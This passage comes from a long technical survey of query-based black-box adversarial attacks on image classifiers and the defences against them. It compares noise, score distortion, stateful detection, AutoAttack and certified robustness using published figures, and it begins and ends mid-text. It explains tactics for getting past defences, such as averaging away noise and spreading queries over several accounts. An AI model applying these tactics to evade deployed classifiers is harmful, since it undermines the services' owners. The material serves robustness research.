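bits. This is 1 bit when *p* is one half, and since only half of the queries are then flagged, the attacker learns two bits per flagged query. Debenedetti and colleagues use this second figure to compare ways of searching.

Counting bits could put labels and scores on one scale without depending on anyone's price list, but it measures how much the answers could reveal, not how much of that helps the attacker. On ResNet-50, RayS reached a median distance of 8/255 with at most about 270 bits of answers, while HopSkipJumpAttack took up to 3,600 bits to get equally close. Most of the information HopSkipJumpAttack obtained was either irrelevant to the goal or lost in averaging.

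Fees, accounts and waiting times depend on the service as well as the attack, and they can change quickly while the network stays the same. Query counts are less affected by such changes, so they are the better starting point for comparing networks. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report total and flagged queries separately so that readers can apply their own prices. Readers would also need the number of rounds to estimate the waiting time. For chat systems, researchers first have to decide whether a query is one message or a whole conversation.

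## Defences that raise the count without removing adversarial examples

The owner of a classifier can make an attack take more queries by returning less useful answers. The owner can add noise, distort the scores, withhold them, or block users who send too many similar images. None of these measures moves the decision boundary much, so if an adversarial version of the cat photograph fooled ResNet-50 before, it will usually still fool it.

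Such a defence may raise only Q_A, by exploiting a weakness in the attacks that researchers happened to test. Or it may raise Q\* as well, because the minimum count depends on what the attacker can see. Either way, the nearest adversarial example stays about as close as it was.

### Noise in the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-based Black-Box Attacks*, tested a one-line defence that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every colour value before the network classifies an image. The noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs only from 76.1% to 75.5%. But with 20,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 5, it cut HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate from 99.6% to 8.4%, and the average success rate of six attacks from 87.9% to 10.0%.

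Such small noise has a large effect on the attacks because their steps are even smaller. At an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the cat photograph, the noise typically moves the image nearly 60,000 times as far perpendicular to the boundary as one of HopSkipJumpAttack's probes does, so it determines almost every label the model returns. Ordinary images lie further from the boundary, so the noise affects them less. On CIFAR-10, it changed the label for about 25% of the queries in four decision-based attacks, but for only 2% of ordinary images.

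*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) tested the same idea against attackers who knew about the noise. The attacks had tuned step sizes and could average up to ten answers per image. Each pair in the table gives the figure without noise, then the figure with a noise level of 0.02. The last column is calculated from the others, with a budget of 10,000 queries.

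| Target | Attack | Average queries when successful | Failed | Average with each failure charged 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 137 → 762 | 2% → 11.6% | 334 → 1,834 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Square Attack | 77 → 82 | 0% → 10.1% | 77 → 1,083 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NES | 1,032 → 3,042 | 0% → 24.5% | 1,032 → 4,746 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits | 329 → 391 | 2% → 53.6% | 523 → 5,541 |
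| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SimBA | 1,235 → 825 | 28.1% → 61.2% | 3,698 → 6,440 |

On ImageNet, the noise hardly changes Square Attack's average query count over successful attacks, and it lowers SimBA's. This is survivorship bias again, because the noise mostly turns slow successes into failures, which the average excludes.

Qin and colleagues argue that the protection depends on ν/μ, the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's steps. They prove an upper bound, proportional to (ν/μ + √2/2)², on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs. With ν = 0.02 and NES's usual step of μ = 0.001, the bound is about 860 times its value without noise. *Dashed Line Defense* objects that an upper bound can rise while the actual number of queries stays the same, so a proof of protection needs a lower bound.

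An attacker can also take larger steps. When the noise and the step were both 0.01 on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate, and increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the features in the network's intermediate layers instead of to the image. They report better resistance to both score-based and decision-based attacks, with little loss of accuracy.

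### Averaging the noise away

The attacker can submit the same image several times and average the answers. Suppose the noise gives the loss a standard deviation of σ. If the service draws fresh noise for every query, the average of *n* answers has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. To bring this down to the size of a loss change Δ, the attacker needs about

*n* = (σ/Δ)²

repeats. With σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.02, that is 25. If Δ is only 0.01, it is 100, so the noise costs the attacker most when each step improves the loss only slightly.

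Averaging 25 answers for a new image lets the attacker compare its loss with the current image's correctly about 84% of the time, against 58% for a single answer and 98% for 100 answers. These figures assume that the attacker already knows the current image's loss accurately and that the noise follows a normal distribution. Repeating each query 25 times raises Square Attack's count on ResNet-50 from 73 to 1,825, which is a large increase but well within the usual budget of 10,000.

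Byun and colleagues object that averaging doesn't recover the noiseless loss. Their example is *F*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*x*, the sum of the squared entries of *x*. At *x* = 0 the function is 0, but with noise in each of *d* entries the average approaches *d*σ², or about 15 for *d* = 150,528 and σ = 0.01. This seems less damaging to the attack than it sounds, because the attacker has to fool the classifier that the service runs, noise included, and the average describes that classifier.

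In experiments, averaging has helped some attacks much more than others. Qin and colleagues gave Square Attack 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, and averaging ten outputs for each input it tried cut its failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%. NES did slightly worse with averaging, probably because averaging left it fewer steps.

Byun and colleagues found that noise lowered HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 89.2% to 22.7% within 10,000 queries. When the attack replaced each answer with a majority vote over five answers, the rate fell further, to 18.2%. Voting helped the attack only with far more queries. With 200,000, votes over 20 answers raised the success rate from 31.0% to 46.6%.

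### PopSkipJump

Repeating every query equally often wastes queries because some answers are noisier than others and some matter more. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigns HopSkipJumpAttack for classifiers with random answers. In the original attack, one wrong answer during the binary search can send the search to the wrong half of the line, and the next batch of probes then reveals almost nothing.

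PopSkipJump assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line from the misclassified image to the original:

*p*(*x*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) · *S*(*s*(*x* − *z*)),

where *S* rises from 0 to 1, *z* is the position of the boundary, *s* is the steepness of the curve and *e* is a background error rate. After each query, the attack updates its estimates of all three and chooses the next position on the line to be as informative as possible. It stops when ten more search queries would save no more than ten queries in the gradient estimate.

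The same estimates determine how many probes to send. If the boundary is sharp and noise reverses each answer with probability *e*, the batch must be 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as large to give an equally accurate gradient. That factor is 1.23 for an error rate of 5%, 1.56 for 10% and 25 for 40%. PopSkipJump also uses probes about 1,700 times the original length on CIFAR-10. Longer probes made no significant difference on noiseless networks, but they make the answers far less sensitive to noise.

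In one test, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues randomly changed a share of the labels that an MNIST classifier returned. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance each attack reached, divided by the square root of the number of pixels.

| Labels changed | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJumpAttack | HopSkipJumpAttack, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
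| 10% | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.013 |

HopSkipJumpAttack made 0.90 times as many queries as PopSkipJump without noise and 0.74 times as many with 5% of labels changed. This defence made HopSkipJumpAttack's distance almost four times as large. If HopSkipJumpAttack's query count stayed the same, the defence raised the count of PopSkipJump, the better attack, by about 22%, which is roughly what the formula predicts.

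On 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested three randomised defences: input noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. At every noise level, PopSkipJump got about as close to the original images after 32 iterations as HopSkipJumpAttack did on the undefended network. They conclude that such defences offer "almost no extra robustness" to decision-based attacks.

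This conclusion is about distance, not the query count, which did rise. At high noise levels, PopSkipJump sometimes needed a million queries per image, so a service that cut users off after 10,000 would have stopped it. The query count would probably be higher on ImageNet, because the batch size needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of colour values, and the cat photograph has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The evaluation also slightly favoured the attack, since the researchers used the network's true scores to move each final image exactly onto the boundary.

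HopSkipJumpAttack with majority votes needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to find adversarial examples equally close to the original input, but longer probes removed much of that gap. Byun and colleagues presumably used the usual short probes when they measured an attack success rate of 8.4%, so a large part of the apparent protection may have come from probes that were too short.

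### Scores that mislead the search

A defender can also alter the scores after the network has computed them, keeping the winning label on top. Every adversarial example then stays exactly where it was. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divide the margin *L* into intervals of length τ = 6 and reverse its direction within each one. In the simplest version,

reported margin = 2⌊*L*/τ⌋τ + τ − *L*,

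where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The cat photograph's margin of 2.7 becomes 3.3. If Square Attack finds a change that lowers the true margin to 2.6, the reported margin rises to 3.4 and the attack discards the improvement.

After 2,500 Square Attack queries per image on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, an undefended network classified 0.09% of images correctly, compared with 80.6% for the same network with altered scores and 67.4% for an adversarially trained network. Altering the scores didn't reduce accuracy for ordinary users, and the full method also adjusted the confidence scores to match the network's actual accuracy more closely. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't improve worst-case robustness or protect against transfer or decision-based attacks.

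When attackers searched in the opposite direction, the accuracy of the simple version of the defence after 100 queries fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. A second version, which bends the margin into a sine wave, kept accuracy at 76.4%.

In 2026, *Dashed Line Defense* retested both versions with an attack that changes direction whenever it stops making progress. The table shows the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs after 2,500 queries each, with ε = 0.05. The last column shows results for the defence that the paper proposes.

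| Version of Square Attack | No defence | Input noise, 0.02 | Reversed scores | Sine wave | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Changes direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts some worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts fewer worse images over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

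Of all the defences, reversing the scores works best against the standard attack but worst against an attack that changes direction. Input noise is more effective against that attack, but none of the four versions of the attack averages repeated answers, which is the natural way to counter noise.

Within each interval, the new defence switches between a rule that lowers the reported margin as the true margin falls and one that raises it. With the paper's settings, a true margin of 2.7 is reported as 3.69 and one of 2.6 as 1.02. Square Attack accepts a change that lowers the true margin from 2.7 to 2.6, then gets stuck because every smaller positive margin is reported as more than 1.02. After that, it can progress only through a single change large enough to flip the label.

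The paper proves a strong result for a version that picks the rule at random. If the original margin is at least τ, the standard search succeeds with a probability of at most

*p*^⌊(τ − *m*)/*m*⌋,

even with unlimited queries, where *p* is the probability of the first rule and *m* limits how much one step can change the margin. For *p* = 0.5, τ = 6 and *m* = 0.5, this is less than one in 2,000. The query count of that particular search is then almost always infinite, although the adversarial examples are all still there.

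The new defence's lowest accuracy, 60.9%, is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack that produced it is so slow that it leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%. A better adapted attack might lower the accuracy much further. Decision-based attacks already avoid the altered scores, since they use only the labels, which the defence doesn't change. RayS, for example, needed a median of only 296 queries on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same ε, and altered scores would not have slowed it. For any defence that alters scores but not labels, the query count of the best decision-based attack remains an upper bound on Q\*.

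### Withholding the scores

A service that returns only the label forces every attacker to use a decision-based attack. Byun and colleagues tested three decision-based and three score-based attacks on an undefended ResNet-50. Within 5,000 queries, the decision-based attacks succeeded on 36% to 64% of images, while the score-based attacks succeeded on 74% to 95%. But by 20,000 queries, the decision-based HopSkipJumpAttack had reached 99.6%, slightly more than the best score-based attack. Withholding the scores therefore delayed an attacker using HopSkipJumpAttack but hardly reduced the eventual success rate.

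Withholding confidence scores also harms honest users. Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that real services have to return the scores so that users know when a prediction is likely to be wrong. They also say that decision-based attacks need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens. The difference may be much smaller under an ℓ∞ limit, where the decision-based attack RayS needed a median of 296 queries.

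### Recognising similar queries

Similar-query detectors leave the model's answers unchanged and monitor each user's queries. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) trained a neural network to give similar codes to images that look alike. Their detector stores the codes of a user's recent queries and measures the average distance from each new code to the 50 nearest stored ones. If that distance falls below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

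The detector makes the attacker lose accounts, but it doesn't reduce the information each query returns. In targeted, label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, while NES averaged 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks still succeeded every time. Each triggered one detection per 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. An attacker with ten accounts could therefore send about 510 queries. The protection weakens as attacks need fewer queries. At the same detection rate, RayS's median of 296 queries on ResNet-50 would trigger only about six detections. Transfer attacks send no queries before the final image, so the detector cannot stop them.

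*Blacklight* (2020) compares short fingerprints of images and reports that it often detects attacks after a handful of queries, even when they would need thousands to succeed. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) later found Blacklight and three other detectors highly vulnerable to adapted attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) claims that an adapted attack succeeded against its new detector only by adding substantial noise to the image. The detector's designers ran that test themselves, and the earlier detectors also did well in their own designers' tests.

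A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also flags more honest users. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set theirs so that 0.1% of ordinary training images would trigger it, and acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. At 0.1%, a service with a million ordinary queries a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rate to show how this trade-off limits such detectors.

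### Comparing a noisy network with a robust one

An attacker who has no surrogate model and must stop after a few thousand queries may well fail against these defences, which gives the owner of a rate-limited service a benefit with few drawbacks. But the results can mislead someone who uses them to compare networks. In the ImageNet tests by Byun and colleagues, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded within 20,000 queries on 36.0% of images against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but on only 8.4% against an ordinary ResNet-50 with input noise. The noisy network looks far more robust by that measure, although adversarial training is the defence that moves errors further from the original images.

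A defence that raises the query count without removing adversarial examples may not protect a model when the attacker has another source of information. Byun and colleagues found that noise alone could not effectively stop an attack that used gradients from surrogate models, and they do not claim that it stops white-box attacks.

When a network combines adversarial training with input noise, a single failure rate does not separate their effects. Qin and colleagues measured Square Attack's failure rate against such a network on CIFAR-10 at 73.0% with the noise on and 49.9% with it off. An owner concerned only with attackers who have limited queries can use the first figure, but the second is the better guide to how close the network's errors lie to the original inputs.

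## Query counts against white-box and certified robustness

A noisy network and an adversarially trained one may both withstand 20,000 queries for different reasons. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on queries. The usual one is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly no matter what change within ε an attacker makes.

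Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, but Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe how to bound it from both sides. An attack gives an upper bound because it may miss adversarial examples. A proof gives a lower bound because it may fail to cover images that are in fact safe. So

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack.

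Black-box attacks belong on the right of this inequality along with white-box ones. If a black-box attack breaks more images than a white-box attack within the same limit, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples.

### Sixteen ImageNet networks

Maho and colleagues measured the half-distortion, the distance that halves accuracy, for the 16 networks in ROBIC under a white-box attack and under SurFree with 5,000 queries. The white-box attack follows the gradient to a misclassified image and then reduces the size of the change. The table shows nine of the networks. Distances are the root mean square change per colour value, in 8-bit steps. For the cat photograph, one step corresponds to an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5. The last column is calculated from the other two.

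| Network | White-box attack | SurFree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 2.56 | 9.88 | 4 |
| EfficientNet, AdvProp (a form of adversarial training) | 0.31 | 4.35 | 14 |
| EfficientNet, NoisyStudent training | 0.19 | 2.37 | 12 |
| AlexNet | 0.19 | 2.17 | 11 |
| EfficientNet, standard training | 0.17 | 3.56 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, weights from the timm library | 0.15 | 4.35 | 29 |
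| SEResNeXt50 | 0.12 | 5.01 | 42 |
| ResNet-50, weights from the torchvision library | 0.10 | 2.77 | 28 |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 2.44 | 27 |

Maho and colleagues see a negative correlation between the two measures, with a few exceptions. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50 leads on both by a wide margin. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the 16 networks' results, depends heavily on which networks are included.

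| Networks included | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.14 |
| Without the adversarially trained ResNet-50 | −0.04 |
| Also without VGG16 and AdvProp, which the paper names as exceptions | −0.27 |
| Without the adversarially trained ResNet-50, AlexNet and NoisyStudent | 0.37 |

With so few networks, chance could plausibly produce a correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the results don't establish a negative relation. They suggest that SurFree's distance is a poor predictor of white-box distance among ordinary networks, although both measures distinguish the one network with strong adversarial training from the others.

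The robustness ranking of two models can reverse between white-box and black-box attacks even when the models share an architecture. Compared with standard training, NoisyStudent training made EfficientNet slightly harder to fool with the white-box attack but clearly easier to fool with SurFree.

The paper gives two contradictory explanations for the difference between the measures. According to the discussion of results, black-box robustness reflects how complex the boundaries between classes are, and white-box robustness reflects how close images lie to them. According to the conclusion, black-box robustness indicates how far images lie from the boundaries, and white-box robustness indicates how curved the boundaries are.

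The measurements fit the first explanation better. On the torchvision ResNet-50, the white-box attack halved the accuracy with changes equivalent to moving one colour value in a hundred by a single step. SurFree needed changes 28 times as large, so its distance cannot be the distance to the nearest boundary. Maho and colleagues found that three white-box attacks reached the same half-distortion on EfficientNet when given enough computation, while SurFree and RayS levelled off at different distances. The agreement among the three attacks suggests that the white-box distance depends less on the choice of attack, though it doesn't prove that no attack could do better.

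These distances were measured at a fixed query budget, so they give only limited information about query counts. SurFree's half-distortion was 2.77 on the torchvision ResNet-50 and 4.35 on the timm version. For any distance limit between those two values, SurFree needs at most 5,000 queries to halve the torchvision model's accuracy and more than 5,000 to halve the timm model's. At other limits, the order could differ.

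### Networks that only looked robust to white-box attacks

White-box distances can also mislead. The standard white-box attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps along the gradient and moves the image back within ε of the original whenever it leaves that range. If the network has gradient masking, these steps don't help find an adversarial example, and restarting PGD from many random points may not fix the problem.

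*Square Attack* demonstrates this with ℓ2-limited attacks on an MNIST network adversarially trained for the ℓ∞ norm. The table gives the network's remaining accuracy after each attack. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
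| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At ε = 2.5, the network withstands PGD with 100 restarts on more than a third of the images, but a single run of Square Attack shows that its robust accuracy is at most 2.4%. An estimate based on PGD alone would be at least fifteen times too high.

SignHunter is a black-box attack, but it still had this problem and did much worse than PGD. Its ℓ2 version changes every pixel by the same amount, ε/√*d*. MNIST images have *d* = 784 pixels, so at ε = 2.5 each pixel changes by only 0.09. The network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, so SignHunter was searching the part of the permitted range where the network was strongest.

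The same paper tested a defence that averages a network's outputs over random points around the input. At ε = 8/255, PGD reduced its accuracy to 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, while Square Attack reduced it to 15.8% and 0.4%. On the MNIST networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, one run of PGD left accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%. PGD needed 10,000 restarts to reduce these to 4.1% and 5.0%, about the same as Square Attack achieved in a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

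Decision-based attacks can expose masked gradients too. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack against three defended MNIST classifiers with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. The first used defensive distillation, which masks a network's gradients by training it on another network's output probabilities. The attack broke 86% of the images within 1,000 queries and 99% within 50,000. The second took a majority vote over random points near the input, and the attack broke 82% of the images within 2,000 queries. The third was adversarially trained, and the attack broke only 11.0% of the images with 50,000 queries.

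In this test, the success rates clearly separated the network with real protection from the other two. Other attacks were still needed to support the result for the 89% of images that withstood 50,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report that the remaining accuracy, 87.58%, was close to the best white-box result.

### Square Attack inside AutoAttack

Researchers now combine white-box and black-box attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which consists of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that stays the same when all of a network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth is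 one run of the black-box Square Attack with 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The table shows the accuracy of five networks under Square Attack alone, under whichever of the three gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy the most, and under all four attacks together.

| Network | No attack | Square Attack | Best gradient-based attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
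| CIFAR-10, most robust under AutoAttack | 89.69% | 66.63% | 59.54% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10, highest accuracy under Square Attack | 93.79% | 71.43% | 0.53% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, tested at ε = 0.031 | 79.28% | 20.44% | 32.34% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, trained for certification | 98.38% | 93.97% | 94.88% | 93.96% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 63.4% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 27.6% |

Square Attack usually finds fewer adversarial examples than the best gradient-based attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But on all nine MNIST networks it was the strongest of the four attacks or tied for strongest, and on the third network in the table it exposed weaknesses that the gradient-based attacks missed. It is mainly useful as a safeguard against masked gradients.

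In the ImageNet row, about 74% of the images that the network classified correctly withstood 5,000 queries. Gradient-based attacks then found adversarial examples for about two in five of these images, so their high query counts reflected the limits of the black-box search. No attack succeeded on the rest, so the cause of their high counts is still unknown.

Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255, enough for a better comparison than ROBIC allows. Accuracy after 5,000 Square Attack queries is also closer to a query count than a distance is, since it gives one point on the success curve, apart from images the network already misclassified. The rank correlation between accuracy under Square Attack and under the full AutoAttack, calculated from the published results, is only 0.24.

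That low figure combines two very different groups of networks. For 16 of them, the accuracy reported by the defence's designers was about right, within six percentage points of AutoAttack's result. The correlation in this group is 0.96, so Square Attack ranks these networks almost perfectly. For the other nine, the reported accuracy was badly wrong, and AutoAttack lowered it by more than 11 points. The correlation there is 0.02, which means Square Attack gives practically no information about their order.

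This is probably the best evidence available that query-based results can describe a model, but the split into groups relies on AutoAttack, which needs the weights. An evaluator who can only send queries doesn't know which group a network belongs to, and would have given the top rank to a network whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced to 0.26%.

A median query count would have been even less useful. On 23 of the 25 networks, more than half of the correctly classified images withstood all 5,000 queries, so the median would be "more than 5,000" for each of them. For robust networks, *Square Attack* similarly treats the remaining accuracy as the important result and the number of queries used in successful attacks as secondary.

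### What the RobustBench leaderboard measures

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Square Attack runs last, so it queries only images that have withstood three gradient-based attacks. RobustBench ranks models by accuracy, regardless of how many queries Square Attack used.

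Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have gradients that are generally zero, give random outputs, or run an optimisation procedure for every input. Such designs often make standard attacks harder without making the model much more robust. This rule excludes the noise defences that did well against HopSkipJumpAttack.

The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. In 2021 its three leading CIFAR-10 entries had accuracies of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and other attacks had lowered these by at most 0.06 points. This close agreement makes the ranking more credible, but the figures are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the outside tests of the 2021 entries combined AutoAttack with a similar gradient-based method. By 2023 the leading accuracy was 71.07%.

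Chen and Gu's leaderboard ranked defences by their accuracy under RayS, a black-box attack. Croce and colleagues found that its results tended to overestimate robustness, even compared with the defences' original evaluations. RayS was therefore not a reliable test of robust networks, although it needs few queries to fool ordinary ones.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticizes RobustBench's test as too severe, arguing that AutoAttack's changes at ε = 8/255 are so easy to detect that they would seldom succeed in practice. This may be a good objection to using the leaderboard to predict real attacks, but it is less relevant to measuring how close a network's errors lie to its inputs, since a detector doesn't move the decision boundary.

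### The price of not having the weights

Setting ε at the distance that a white-box attack reaches makes a query count less arbitrary. The count then measures how many queries an attacker needs to make up for not having the weights. Chen and colleagues made this comparison between HopSkipJumpAttack and two targeted white-box attacks: C&W, which minimises ℓ2 distance, and BIM, a relative of PGD that works with ℓ∞ distance.

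| Images | Average white-box distance | Queries for targeted HopSkipJumpAttack | Queries for the untargeted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 (ℓ2), 0.014 (ℓ∞) | 5,000–10,000 | Not compared |
| ImageNet | 0.96 (ℓ2), 0.01 (ℓ∞) | More than 25,000 | 10,000–15,000 |

On ImageNet, the untargeted comparison favors HopSkipJumpAttack because the white-box attacks had to produce a chosen label, which is harder. In the targeted comparison, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distances after 20,000 queries were still roughly ten times the white-box averages. Medians and averages are also not strictly comparable, so the query counts are only approximate.

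A more basic problem with this threshold as a measure of robustness is that it can make a robust network look easier to attack than an ordinary one. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJumpAttack did about as well as BIM and C&W with only 1,000 queries, because having the weights didn't help those attacks much. With 50,000 queries, it broke 11.0% of the images at the ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, while BIM broke 7.4%. Similarly, in ROBIC, SurFree's distance was 28 times the white-box distance on an ordinary ResNet-50 but only four times on the adversarially trained one.

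More queries also make the attack only slightly stronger on the robust MNIST networks. One run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries reduced the accuracy of the best-known adversarially trained network to 88.56%. In a separate test, 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each reduced it to 88.25%. The second test used up to 200 times as many queries to fool the network on about 31 more images out of 10,000. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%, so here the flat success curve and the white-box attacks give similar estimates of robustness.

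### Inside and outside a certified radius

Agreement between attacks, however close, leaves open the possibility that a better one will appear. A certificate removes it for some images. If *R* is the certified radius at an image *x*, the network gives every image within *R* of *x* the same label. When that label is correct and ε is no larger than *R*, no adversarial example exists, and

Q\*(*f*, *x*, ε) = ∞.

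If a model is certified to have no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation around an input, no existing or future attack can succeed there, however many queries it makes. This is the only case in which an infinite query count is certainly a property of the model.

When the attacker may change an image by more than *R*, the certificate gives no information about the query count. Two networks can have the same certified radius and the same distance to the nearest error but different counts. Suppose both have a certified radius of 1 at the cat photograph, the nearest error is 1.1 away, and the attacker may change the photograph by up to 2. In one network, the boundary is a flat surface and everything behind it is misclassified, so a gradient-estimating attack should find an error quickly. In the other, the only errors within the limit lie in a tiny pocket, and an attacker may need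 an enormous number of queries to find it.

Training for certification also does not guarantee better results against attacks. In the earlier comparison of eight CIFAR-10 models, the provably trained model was easier to fool than both adversarially trained models under all three black-box attacks. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large changes to the input.

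One MNIST network in their tests has both a certificate and attack results, which together put tight limits on the success curve. The certificate proves a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack left 93.96%. On the 10,000 test images, the figures work out as follows:

| Images | Number | Query count |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 162 | No attack needed |
| Broken by AutoAttack | 442 | Finite for at least one attack |
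| Neither broken nor certified | 64 | Unknown |
| Certified | 9,332 | Infinite for every attack |

Square Attack alone broke 441 images (4.5% of those attacked) with its 5,000 queries, and the certificate caps the number that can be broken at 506 (5.1%). A larger budget or a better attack could therefore break at most 65 more. Without the certificate, the 4.5% success rate might have meant that the search was too short.

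### Sampling error in randomized smoothing

Certificates of this kind are hard to obtain for large networks. Randomized smoothing is an alternative that requires only the ability to run the network. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the most common label. This resembles the input-noise defences, but the vote makes a proof possible. If the correct label has probability *p* > 1/2 under the noise, the majority label stays the same within an ℓ2 distance of

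*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The owner can't calculate *p* exactly and has to estimate a lower bound from a finite number of runs.

If all *n* runs return "tabby cat" and the owner accepts a 0.1% risk of issuing a false certificate, the highest lower bound on *p* is 0.001^(1/*n*). This gives a radius of 1.5σ with 100 runs, 2.5σ with 1,000, and 3.8σ with 100,000. The network is the same in each case, so the certified radius also depends on how many queries the owner makes. For σ = 0.25, even 100,000 unanimous runs give a certified radius of only 0.95, well short of the ℓ2 limit of 5 in Square Attack's ImageNet tests.

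The guarantee also applies to the exact majority label, which a deployed service can only estimate. Near the edge of the certified radius, the correct label's share of the votes may be barely above one half. A service that takes 100 votes per query could then return the wrong label almost half the time, and an attacker who repeats the query will sometimes see an error inside the certified radius. The service can reduce this risk by taking more votes or declining to answer when the vote is close.

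## Lower bounds on the number of queries

Outside a certified radius, measured counts bound Q\* only from above. To guarantee that an attacker needs at least *L* queries, someone has to prove that

*L* ≤ Q\*(*f*, *x*, ε).

The proof has to cover every attack with the same knowledge, even one that nobody has invented yet.

### A bound for the worst case

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* proves an early lower bound for two-class classifiers in which one class occupies a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). The attacker starts inside the region and looks for an input outside it that is almost as close as possible to the starting point. In *D* dimensions, any algorithm that receives only labels needs at least *D* queries in the worst case. For any algorithm that makes fewer, the proof constructs two classifiers that return the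 same answers to all its queries but have no near-optimal evading input in common, so whatever the attacker submits fails on at least one of them.

For an image the size of the cat photograph, *D* is 150,528, yet RayS fooled ResNet-50 with a median of 296 queries. The two results are compatible because RayS only had to get within ε, which is easier than getting close to the minimum distance. Also, nobody has shown that ResNet-50's "tabby cat" region is convex. Even if it were, a worst-case bound shows only that some classifier in the family is hard to attack, and ResNet-50 could be easier to attack than that one.

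### An average over training samples

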